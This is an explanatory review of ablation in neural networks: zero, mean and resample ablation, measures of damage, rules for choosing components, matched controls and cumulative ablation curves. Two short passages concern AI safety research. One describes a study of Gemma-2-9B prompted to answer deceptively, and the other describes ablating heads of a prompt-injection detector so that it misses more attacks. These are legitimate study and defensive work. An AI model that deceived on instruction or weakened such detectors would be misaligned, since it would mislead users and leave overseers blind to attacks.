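# Ablating many neural network components at once: selection, compensation and reversed effects

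## What ablation removes and how its effect is measured

Ablation is a way to find out what part of a system does by removing it and seeing what changes. In a neural network, this means overwriting the output of some part while the network runs, then comparing the network's behaviour with and without the change. The method resembles lesion studies in neuroscience, but the conditions are much more favourable. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that researchers know a network's full structure and every parameter, can read all its internal values at once, and can run long chains of interventions quickly. However, the parameters have no obvious meaning, and ablation is one of the main ways to look for it.

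Researchers often overwrite one part at a time. When they overwrite many together, the joint damage can be far more or far less than the sum of the separate damages, and sometimes the behaviour moves in the opposite direction to the one the experimenter wanted. This matters in practice because people now use such measurements to decide what to change in a model. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, counts the choice of which attention heads to remove among the decisions that internal estimates already guide.

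### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token's position it keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers: 768 of them in GPT-2 small, a model of 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019 and that recurs throughout this literature. The vector begins as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream. If z is the stream after a given layer, a the output of that layer's attention and m the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), then

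z(layer) = z(layer before) + a + m.

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, then uses them to add transformed information from those positions to the stream at the current position. Heads can therefore carry information from one token to another. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a single number from the stream and adds back a fixed direction scaled by that number. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and "head 9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

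After the last layer, the model rescales the stream (normalization) and converts it into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A final function turns the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum of contributions from the separate parts if the rescaling is held fixed.

Heads, neurons and layers are parts of the architecture, and each may do more than one job. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found a head in the model Pythia-1.4B that promotes "Tuesday" after "Monday" and "2" after "1", and also helps to complete acronyms. Removing the head disturbs both abilities. Researchers can instead ablate the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's internal vectors as sums of learned directions, only a few of which are active on any one input. Each direction is a feature. Gould and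 colleagues describe one that is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "February" and "second". They ablate such a feature by removing its contribution from the rebuilt vector and leaving the others in place.

A *component* is any neuron, head, layer or feature that can be ablated separately. The *set size* is the number of components ablated at once.

### What to write in the component's place

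A transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes. Later layers will read something from the stream whatever the experimenter does, so every ablation writes in a replacement, and three are in common use. To see how they differ, it helps to split a component's output on an input x into its average over many inputs and the deviation peculiar to this one, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does for attention heads:

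output(x) = average + deviation(x).

If a head's output along some direction averages 5 and is 6 on the current input, it deviates from its average by 1.

- Zero ablation writes 0 and removes both terms. It asks how the network behaves when the component contributes nothing at all.
- Mean ablation writes 5. It asks how much the behaviour depends on what the component has picked up from this particular input.
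- Resample ablation writes the component's value on some other input, say 3. It asks what happens when the component carries information about the wrong input.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to 0, which is an arbitrary value for the network. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that it gave noisy results. They suggest that later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output, say 5, as a constant. If so, replacing it with 0 disrupts them even if the component carried no useful information about the input. Mean ablation avoids this, though the mean may be a value that the component never outputs on any real sentence.

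The components that resampling reveals depend on which other input is used. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping values between them reveals components that respond to which leader is named. It misses components that only register that the answer must be a country, because they behave the same on both prompts.

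Each of these replacements does more than remove information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the model process the input as if it were a different one, or in a way that it never processed any input in training. Their remedy is to replace the component's output with the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least. The amount of spoofing depends on the replacement, and this dependence becomes important when many components are ablated at once.

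### The indirect object task

Much of what researchers know about joint ablation comes from a single sentence pattern. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), can be solved by collecting the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues traced the model's behaviour on the task to 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups by function.

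Information passes through the groups roughly as follows. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads supply the same signal by another route, with help from previous token heads, which copy information about each token onto the token after it. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) bring the signal to the end of the prompt, where it turns the attention of later heads, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, which raises the logit of "Mary". Negative name movers attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Backup name movers do not normally copy the name to the output, but start to do so when the name movers are ablated.

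Wang and colleagues ablated components by replacing their activations with mean activations. They averaged over sentences with the same grammatical form as the IOI sentences but with three unrelated names. Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would have preserved whatever they all have in common, including the fact that one name occurs twice, which the heads use.

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and a larger model may not divide the work this way. Researchers still study it because the roles of its heads are unusually well mapped. For instance, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) remeasured the individual and joint effects of all 26 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts.

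### Four measures of the damage

Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.5 and "John" 0.1, with the remaining 0.4 spread over thousands of other tokens. After an ablation, "Mary" still has 0.5, but "John" has risen to 0.4 and the other tokens' total has fallen to 0.1, with their relative proportions unchanged. The usual measures of an ablation's effect produce very different results for this change.

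| Measure | Definition | Intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | logit of the right answer minus logit of a specified wrong one; equal to ln(0.5/0.1) in the intact model | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy | share of prompts on which the right answer comes first | right | right |
| Loss | −ln of the probability of the right token | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| KL divergence | sum over all tokens of p ln(p/q), with p the intact and q the ablated probability | 0 | 0.42 |

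Accuracy and loss do not change, although the model has come close to preferring the wrong name. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports a similar experimental result in another model, OLMoE 1B-7B. Ablating its S-inhibition heads reduced the logit difference on IOI from 3.95 to 0.95, while accuracy stayed the same. The right name went from about 52 times as probable as the wrong one to less than three times as probable, so the model still preferred it.

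Accuracy also depends on which alternatives the right answer is compared with. GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' prompts, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which treats the right name as the expected next token, reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on IOI. The templates may account for some of the gap, but in Wang and colleagues' data the right name receives only 49% of the probability on average, which leaves a large share for words that are not names.

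Loss is a suitable measure when a behaviour has no single right and wrong answer to compare. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) measured how much a model gains from having read more text by taking its loss at the 500th token minus its loss at the 50th. They then checked how ablating heads affected this difference.

When the measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, chiefly because contributions to the residual stream add up in logits but not in probabilities. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend the logit difference, partly because it detects components that work against the right answer, which probability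 can miss. However, the difference can grow because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell, so a careful experimenter also looks at the two logits separately.

KL divergence measures change across the whole output distribution and does not require choosing a pair of answers. However, it is never negative, and improvements increase it just as other changes do, so it cannot show by itself that an ablation moved behaviour in the opposite direction.

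All four are usually averages over many prompts, which can hide large differences between prompts. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, one measure of a head's separate effect had a standard deviation across prompt pairs that exceeded its average size for 22 of the 26 heads.

### Direct and total effect

Ablating a component affects the output directly, by changing the component's own contribution to the logits, and indirectly, by changing the input of every later component that reads from the residual stream. The total effect includes both. To measure it, one overwrites the component, lets all later layers recompute, and compares the output with that of the intact run. To measure the direct effect, one overwrites the component but holds every other component at its value from the intact run. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) defines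 the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect.

The direct effect is easy to compute, because the stream is a sum. If the component's output was a and the replacement is b, McGrath and colleagues show that

direct effect on a logit = (b − a) · w / s,

where w is the direction in the stream that the model reads off as that logit and s is the scale of the final normalization, held at its intact value. For a logit difference, w is the direction for "Mary" minus the direction for "John". A name mover has a large direct effect on this quantity. An S-inhibition head matters mainly by changing where the name movers attend, and its effect is therefore mostly indirect.

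The total effect of an ablation can be smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a component should also disrupt whatever depends on it. McGrath and colleagues give a toy model in which the total effect is zero. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is the component, equal to 3 in the intact network, and f is a later part that can react to it. Setting x to 0 with f held fixed lowers y by 3, which is the direct effect. If f can react, y may stay the same for either of two reasons. If f was 0 and rises to 3 when x is removed, y stays at 3 because the later part replaces the lost contribution. If f always equals −x, y is 3 − 3 = 0 before the ablation and 0 + 0 = 0 after it, because the later part was already cancelling x. The total effect is zero in both cases, so measuring it alone cannot distinguish them from each other or from a component that does nothing.

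### From one component to many

Any experiment that ablates many components together raises three questions: what rule the experimenter used to choose them, how many were ablated at once, and how the rest of the network responded. Testing the components one at a time cannot answer these questions.

Suppose a network's logit difference is 1 from the rest of the network plus a contribution from two heads, A and B, each of which supplies a signal of 2. In one network either head is enough, so the logit difference is 1 + max(A, B). In another both are necessary, so it is 1 + min(A, B). In both networks the logit difference is 3 when intact and 1 when A and B are set to zero together, so the joint loss is 2. Zeroing the heads one at a time gives losses that sum to 0 + 0 = 0 in the first network and 2 + 2 = 4 in the second, and neither sum equals the joint loss. In the first network, a ranking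 by separate effect would also put A and B at the bottom, and an experimenter who ablated only one head at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Heimersheim and Nanda use such OR and AND arrangements to explain what patching experiments miss. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports a similar example from a real model, GPT-2 small. The experiment replaced the outputs of heads at the last token of an IOI prompt with their values on a donor prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the logit difference moved towards the donor's, from 0 for no movement to 1 for all the way. Replacing a single head moved it by at most 0.073. If the effects added, two heads would move it by at most 0.146 and three by at most 0.219, but the best pair moved it by 0.466 and a set of three S-inhibition heads moved it by at least 0.9.

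## Choosing components by activation magnitude or by other rules

An experimenter who wants to ablate 16 features out of 16,384, or 5% of a model's neurons, needs a rule for choosing them. The usual procedure is to score every component, rank them and ablate those at the top, or those at the bottom if the aim is to find parts the model can do without. Some scores can be computed from the weights alone, while others require a separate experiment on each component. Different scores often put different components at the top of the ranking.

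### The rules and their costs

Let a be a component's activation on some input, w the weights through which it writes to the residual stream, and y the behaviour of interest, such as a logit difference. Averages are over a set of prompts.

| Rule | Score of a component | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute activation | average absolute value of a | one forward run per prompt |
| Norm after the output projection | average length of the vector a·w that the component adds to the stream | one forward run per prompt |
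| Weight norm | average absolute size of the component's weights | no runs |
| Contrast | average of a on prompts with the behaviour, minus its average on prompts without it | one forward run per prompt |
| Correlation or probe weight | correlation of a with y, or the coefficient of a in a linear model that predicts y | one forward run per prompt, plus the fit |
| Single-ablation effect | average of y after the ablation minus y before it | one extra forward run per component per prompt |
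| Attribution | average of edit × gradient | one forward and one backward run per prompt |
| Random choice | a random number | no runs |

Activation-based rules take little compute because a single forward run yields the activations of all components. Measuring the effect of ablating each component separately is the most direct approach, but the number of runs grows with the number of components. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing them all takes 144 extra runs per prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 1.4 million weight rows, which is too many to test separately for most purposes.

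Attribution approximates the single-ablation effect for all components together. An ablation changes the component's output by some edit; for zero ablation the edit is −a·w. The gradient states how fast y changes as the stream moves in each direction, and a backward run computes it for every position and layer. Multiplying the two gives

estimated effect = edit · gradient.

The estimate is exact when y changes linearly with the edit, but it can fail badly when y levels off. For example, suppose y is the smaller of a and 1, and a is 2. A small change in a doesn't affect y, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0, but setting a to zero lowers y from 1 to 0.

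### Size, effect and sign in three units

Take three units with activations 10, 2 and 5 and output weights 0.01, 1 and −0.8. The output is

10 × 0.01 + 2 × 1 + 5 × (−0.8) = 0.1 + 2 − 4 = −1.9.

| Score | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 10 | 2 | 5 | unit 1 |
| Absolute output weight | 0.01 | 1 | 0.8 | unit 2 |
| Size after the output weight | 0.1 | 2 | 4 | unit 3 |
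| Change in output on removal | −0.1 | −2 | +4 | depends on the aim |

Removing units 1 and 3, which have the two largest activations, raises the output from −1.9 to 2.0. Unit 3 accounts for all of the rise, since removing unit 1 alone would lower the output slightly. Removing unit 2, which makes the largest positive contribution, lowers the output to −3.9.

The unit with the largest activation therefore has almost no effect, and the unit with the largest effect lowers the output. Multiplying each activation by the size of its output weight fixes the first problem but not the second, because the size has no sign. An experimenter can ignore the sign and pick unit 3 if the goal is only to find the unit with the largest effect. To lower the output, the experimenter has to remove unit 2, because removing unit 3 would raise it.

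Here the output weights are enough to determine how a component's output affects the answer. In a transformer, the effect also depends on how later layers process that output, so the gradient replaces the output weight.

### Why observed activations do not settle the matter

In many studies of sparse autoencoder features, researchers choose features without using gradients. They record activations on natural prompts, find features whose activation correlates with a behaviour, and then ablate or amplify those features. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved that such activation records do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do.

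Suppose that on natural prompts two units always have equal activations, x₁ and x₂, and the output y equals their shared value. The formulas y = x₁, y = x₂ and y = 2x₂ − x₁ all fit these data perfectly. When both activations are 3, setting x₁ to zero changes y by −3 under the first formula, by 0 under the second and by +3 under the third. No statistic computed from natural prompts can distinguish the formulas, however many prompts the researcher collects, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal on those prompts and the ablation changes only x₁.

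The theorem generalizes this. Natural prompts vary a network's activations in only some directions. If an edit moves the activations, on average, even partly in a direction in which the prompts never vary them, then one can add any slope along that direction to the network's response without changing any observation. The edit's effect could therefore have any size and either sign. The result covers correlations, contrasts, rank tests and probe weights. It also covers mean activation, which is computed from the activations alone. In Guo and colleagues' own data, nearly the whole edit lay in directions in which the prompts did not vary the activations, because they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, which can vary the activations in at most ten directions out of thousands.

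This limits what records of behaviour alone can prove. Such scores may still pick good features if the network happens to respond as the correlations suggest. A researcher with access to the network can also compute the gradient, which supplies the missing information.

Guo and colleagues then measured how far the two kinds of evidence diverge in practice. They used four models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer, and eleven tasks such as recalling capitals, giving antonyms and identifying indirect objects. For each feature, they fitted a linear probe to predict the log-probability of the right answer from the feature's activity at the last token. They then zeroed features one at a time and compared the effect with two predictions, the gradient times the edit and the probe's coefficient times the change in activity.

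Where the ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 92% of cases on GPT-2, 91% and 93% on the two Gemma models and 97% on Llama. The probe was correct in 21%, 22%, 17% and 35% of cases respectively, below the roughly 50% expected by chance. It reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for the many features that are active only at earlier tokens, and Guo and colleagues count that as a miss. A probe that also read earlier tokens would avoid many of these misses. But when Guo and colleagues refitted the probes to activity averaged over all prompt positions, the predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution for 16 to 54% of features, depending on the model, and still overstated its size.

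Leaving out earlier tokens is one case of a more general error, also seen in the two-unit example. A probe's estimate for a feature includes the influence of everything that varies with it, while ablation changes only that feature. Guo and colleagues derive two further sources of error. One is curvature, which means that the slope of a line fitted across different prompts need not match the network's local slope on any of them. The other is that a feature's activation and the network's sensitivity to it can vary together. Suppose a feature has activation 4 and gradient 1 on one prompt, and activation 0 and gradient −1 on another. Its average activation is 2 and its average gradient is 0, which suggests that removing it does nothing. But removing it lowers y by 4 on the first prompt and by 0 on the second, an average of 2. This last error matters particularly for sparse autoencoder features,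 because most are inactive most of the time.

One example from Guo and colleagues resembles the three units above. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues ranked 39 features for this task with a statistical method that scores how much information a feature's activity gives about the answer, allowing for its overlap with other features. Zeroing the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient closely predicted both results. The 23rd-ranked feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer, which its rank did not indicate. Guo and colleagues chose this example by a rule that required attribution to do better on the task, so it does not show how common the problem is.

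### Looking for dispensable parts and looking for important ones

A rule for ranking components can reliably identify the dispensable ones but fail to identify the important ones, or the reverse. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested for both in five language models: three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The components they ranked were the rows of the weight matrices in the attention and MLP layers. Each row computes one number, and zeroing the row sets that number to zero. They ranked all of a model's rows together, between 377,000 and 3.5 million depending on the model, and zeroed either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked share. Removing the lowest-ranked rows should do little harm if the rule identifies dispensable rows, and removing the highest-ranked rows should do a lot if it identifies important ones.

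They measured harm by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. They tested selection by weight size, by mean activation, at random, and by each weight multiplied by the typical size of its input. They also tested two methods related to attribution. Relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the parts at each layer. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over 16 steps between zero and the actual value, which helps where the response is curved. A final rule averages the ranks from these two methods.

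The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose perplexity was 10.6 when intact.

| Rule | Lowest 5% removed | Lowest 30% removed | Highest 5% removed | Highest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,647 | 762,000 | 101 | 645,000 |
| Weight size | 91,800 | 1,050,000 | 21,800 | 2,030,000 |
| Weight × input size | 77,800 | 360,000 | 38,100 | 976,000 |
| Mean absolute activation | 4,175 | 140,000 | 715,000 | 931,000 |
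| Relevance propagation | 71 | 830 | 611,000 | 8,320,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.3 | 98 | 653,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Average of the last two ranks | 12.6 | 66 | 3,260,000 | 1,540,000 |

Mean activation was a poor way to find dispensable rows. With 5% of rows removed, it did about as well as random selection. At 30%, it left the five models with perplexities between 66,000 and 188 million, while the averaged rank left them between 66 and 187. The averaged rank still did considerable damage, lowering the Llama model's average accuracy on eight standard question sets from 67% to 39%, where guessing would score around 30%.

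Mean activation did much better at finding important rows. Removing the 5% of rows with the highest mean activation gave a perplexity of at least 57,600 in every model, while removing as many random rows never gave more than 15,100. In the Llama model, removing rows by mean activation did as much damage as removing them by integrated gradients. The rest of the Llama column is hard to interpret, because a model that ignored the text and gave equal probability to each of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Higher figures only compare models that predict worse than uniform guessing.

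Sparing the model is also a harder test than breaking it. A rule can break the model by selecting only some of the rows the model needs, but to spare it, the rule must keep every such row out of a set of 413,000, which is 30% of this model's rows. The random results suggest that some rows matter much more than others. Two sets of random rankings, each averaged over three draws, produced perplexities of 101 and 5,647 at the same 5% ablation level, presumably because some draws included a few critical rows.

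Mean activation clearly succeeded at identifying dispensable rows in only one case, Gemma-3-12B. Removing the 10% of rows with the lowest mean activation left perplexity at its intact value of 19.0, whereas removing the 10% ranked lowest by integrated gradients raised it to 57. The nearly inactive rows were evidently safe to remove in this model, but mean activation lost its advantage by the time 15% of rows were removed.

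Eswar and colleagues also checked whether a stable ranking can be trusted. In the Llama model, rankings by mean activation from 8 and from 128 text samples correlated at 0.994, compared with 0.913 for relevance propagation. But ablating components chosen by mean activation damaged the model far more. Mean activation is easy to estimate precisely, but that doesn't show it is the right quantity to rank by.

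### Sets of equal size

The other comparisons test rules for finding components that matter, with the same number of components chosen by each rule. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues used part of the prompts to choose sets of up to ten features, then ablated those sets on the rest. In all 28, ablating sets chosen by attribution changed the log-probability of the right answer more than ablating sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe weight. Attribution also did better than a simple contrast between prompts with high and low answer probabilities in 24 combinations, and better than the statistical method from the "Turkish" example in 23. But the uncertainty interval for the average difference from the statistical method included zero, and the statistical method did better on Gemma-2-2B.

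Features chosen by attribution moved the log-probability far more than those chosen by probe weight. On Gemma-2-9B, the average shifts were 2.17 and 0.03 standard deviations, respectively. Part of this gap arose because the features with the largest probe weights were rarely active on new prompts, so the edits to them were smaller. Dividing each effect by the size of its edit still left attribution ahead of probe weight, correlation and the rank test on every model.

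The attribution sets had another advantage, which came mostly from how the scores were combined rather than from the scores themselves. Guo and colleagues chose these sets to maximize the absolute value of the summed effects, which favours features that push the output in the same direction. The other rules took the features with the highest absolute scores regardless of direction, so their sets could contain features whose effects cancel out. In the three-unit example, removing units 2 and 3 together changes the output by −2 + 4 = 2, which is less than the change of 4 from removing unit 3 alone.

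Selecting features by correlation worked no better in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), which describes a method for improving a model's accuracy and calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy). In the experiment, 300 features were selected by how often they were active and how well they correlated with correctness, then ablated one at a time. The average change in calibration error was 0.0125 percentage points. Re-ranking the features by these measured effects and amplifying the best 128 together made accuracy slightly worse. Effects this small may be mostly noise, in which case ranking features by their single-ablation effects would be unreliable.

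In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared five sets of 16 features from a 16,384-feature autoencoder at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true or false. Their probe was a known direction in the residual stream that separates true statements from false ones. They measured how often an ablation flipped the model's answer and how much it shifted the probe's reading.

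| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the probe, weighted by activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both the probe and the gradient ranking | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe alone | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The gradient's poor results in Tiwari and colleagues' study do not necessarily contradict Guo and colleagues, because the two studies used different scores. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the average size of the gradient without multiplying it by the edit. This corresponds to ranking the three units by output weight alone, and it can select features to which the model would be highly sensitive if they were ever active. Ranking by alignment with the probe has the same defect, since it also ignores how strongly a feature fires. When the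 score includes activation, the probe-based set flips almost three times as many answers.

The success of a probe-based rule also depends on the probe. Removing the probe's entire direction from the stream flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model was using this direction, and 16 well-chosen features recovered nearly all of the effect. A probe that reads information the model does not use would not help in this way. The evidence comes from one layer of one model, and flips count equally whichever way the answer changes. For the set that ranked high on both lists, 86 of 90 flips in one run went from "true" to "false", which made the answers less accurate overall.

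Attention heads have had a similar comparison, on a much smaller scale. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a DeBERTa classifier with 12 layers that detects prompt injection, meaning text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. They scored each head by

influence = (push towards "injection") × (head's share of its layer's attention output) × (layer's share of all attention layers).

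The push is the signed projection of the head's output onto the direction that separates the two classes. The shares measure how much of the stream the head accounts for, so they are closer to a magnitude. The experiment used 30,000 prompts, a third of them attacks, and ablated the six heads ranked highest by the full score, the push alone or the head's share alone.

When heads were selected on correctly detected attacks, ablating those with the highest full score made the classifier miss 257 more attacks, compared with 161 for the push and 117 for the share. When heads were selected on correctly accepted harmless prompts, ablating by full score reduced correct acceptances by only 9, and ablating by share reduced them by 8. Ablating the heads with the largest push increased correct acceptances by 47 and missed attacks by 273, whereas removing heads important for acceptance should have the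 opposite effect. All of these effects are small relative to the roughly 10,000 attacks, and Bouger and colleagues report no comparison with random sets of six heads. The study gives weak support for combining size with direction, and only when heads are selected on attacks.

### What magnitude bounds, and how to control for it

Magnitude limits how much effect an ablation can have. Zeroing a feature subtracts its activation times its direction from the stream, so the length of the edit is the activation times the length of the direction. To a first approximation, the change in y cannot exceed the length of the edit times the length of the gradient. A component with a tiny output therefore has little effect unless the network is extremely sensitive to it. This makes magnitude a reasonable first filter when there are millions of components, provided that it is measured as the norm after the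 output projection. In the three-unit example, an activation of 10 became an edit of only 0.1.

The bound is only an upper limit, so a large output allows a large effect but does not make one likely. It also depends on the replacement value. Under mean ablation, a unit whose activation is always 10 is replaced with 10, so ablating it changes nothing. Because the final normalization rescales the whole residual stream, removing a large output can also amplify what remains.

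Since larger edits can do more harm, a chosen set may beat a random one merely by removing more. A matched control guards against this. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) gives a recipe: add other features to a set in random order until the combined vector they contribute to the stream has nearly the same length as that of the chosen set. Formally, the control set R matches the chosen set S when

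| length(R) − length(S) | ≤ τ · length(S),

where τ is a small tolerance. R may contain more or fewer features than S, so this control equalizes the size of the edit at the expense of the set size.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compared ablating selected features with ablating control sets matched for size and for how often and how strongly their features were active. They used Gemma-2-2B, three types of autoencoder and four tasks that require the model to copy, classify, translate or apply a rule given in the prompt. They selected features that were active on at least 90% of a task's prompts, and required this to hold across prompts built in different ways. Ablating the selected set at the last token lowered accuracy by more than the average of 20 controls in all 12 cases, but the size of the difference varied widely.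 On word classification, removing 9 features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the controls left it at 93.6% on average. On sequence copying with another autoencoder, accuracy was 95.7% after removing 5 selected features and 98.3% after removing the controls.

Hoang and colleagues selected features solely by whether they were consistently active across prompts, which is a more specific criterion than activation magnitude. The selected features had large effects, even though activity does not in general determine a feature's effect. Their controls can only be approximate matches, because the selected set already contains every consistently active feature.

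Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, applied the same idea to individual features that respond to one word and its variants. They paired each feature with a random one from the same autoencoder whose average activation was within a factor of two. Ablating the single-word features lowered the logit of their word more than ablating the controls in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and autoencoder. The difference persisted among the least active quarter of the features. It also remained significant in eight of nine layers tested against controls matched for how closely their directions resembled the word's own vector, a resemblance that could have produced the result.

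Comparisons of selection rules also need to control for depth, meaning how many components are removed from each layer. In the neuron-row audit, Eswar and colleagues counted the rows that each attribution method removed from every layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then removed the same numbers at random within those layers. At 30% removal, integrated gradients gave a perplexity of 98, its control gave 1,301, and rows drawn at random from the whole model gave 762,000. Most of the method's improvement over chance therefore came from which layers it spared. Relevance propagation gave 830, worse than its control's 459, so its choice of rows within layers was worse than random. Without this control, its advantage over random removal from the whole model would have been wrongly attributed to its ranking of rows instead of its choice of layers.

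An alternative to matching is to divide the effect by the size of the edit, but this measures a different quantity. In the three-unit example, unit 3 has a larger effect than unit 2 (4 against 2) but a smaller effect per unit of activation removed (0.8 against 1). Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, found that dividing by edit size can reverse a real comparison between autoencoder features on identical data.

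Noël points out that activation magnitude also affects where researchers measure a feature's effect, even when they selected the feature by another rule, because they commonly measure at the token where the feature is most active. Noël trained six autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting point, with small differences in training. On average, only 13.9% of features were most active at the same token in both autoencoders of a pair. When Noël measured each autoencoder's features at the tokens where that autoencoder activated them most, 7.6% of the variance in effects appeared to come from differences between autoencoders on particular features. That share fell to nearly zero when Noël used the same tokens for all six.

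## How the effect changes as more components are removed

A ranking gives the order in which to remove components but not how many to remove. In cumulative ablation, the experimenter ablates larger and larger sets from the top of the ranking and plots the model's behaviour against set size. Eswar and colleagues measured two points on such a curve when they removed 5% and then 30% of a model's weight rows.

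### The experiment step by step

The experimenter

1. scores every component of the intact model on one set of prompts and ranks them;
2. ablates the top k together and lets the rest of the network recompute;
3. measures the behaviour on other prompts, and usually also the loss on ordinary text, which reveals general damage;
4. ablates several random sets of k components in the same way, matched to the chosen set by layer where possible;
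5. raises k and returns to step 2.

The ranking stays the same, so the top 20 components include the top 10, and the difference between two points on the curve comes from the additional components removed. The random sets produce a second curve, and the gap between the curves at any k estimates how much of the effect depends on which components the experimenter removed.

Random sets become less useful controls as k grows, because they overlap more with the chosen set. If the chosen set is a fraction f of the network, a random set of the same size drawn from the whole network contains, on average, a fraction f of the chosen components. The overlap is negligible when f is 0.01%, but when f is 40%, the control removes an average of 40% of the chosen components.

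### What each shape implies

In this example, four components, A to D, each output 1, and ablation sets that output to 0. The table shows the output of four small networks as the experimenter removes the components in alphabetical order.

| Network output | Intact | A removed | A, B | A, B, C | All | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | early collapse |
| 4 × max(A, B, C, D) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | plateau, then collapse |
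| A + B + C + D | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | steady decline |
| 2B + 2C + 2D − 2A | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | rise before a fall |

If performance collapses early, the behaviour depends on something in the first few components removed, though those components may not carry out the behaviour themselves. For example, if every later layer relies on a component to keep the residual stream within its usual range, removing it will ruin performance on any task, so the experimenter should also test unrelated tasks.

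A plateau is harder to interpret. The removed components may do nothing, or others may be able to replace them. The measure may also be too coarse to show a change, as accuracy often is. The ranking can produce a plateau too. Removing the components of the first network in reverse order gives 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, the same curve as the second network, but only the second network gives this curve in every order.

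Even with a good ranking, the number of components one must remove to destroy a behaviour can differ from the number needed to preserve it. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, measured both in a small image classifier. In its third hidden layer, about 70 of 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 disabled the classifier, while removing all the others had almost no effect. In the fourth layer, 100 neurons were enough for full accuracy, but the classifier kept some of its ability until about 250 were removed.

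A steady decline suggests that many components each make a small, separate contribution, but averaging over prompts can produce the same curve. Suppose each of 100 prompts depends entirely on a different component. Removing these components one at a time lowers accuracy by one percentage point per step, even though each prompt goes from right to wrong in a single step. The curve rises before it falls when the first components removed were opposing the behaviour, as A does in the fourth network.

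### Keystone neurons

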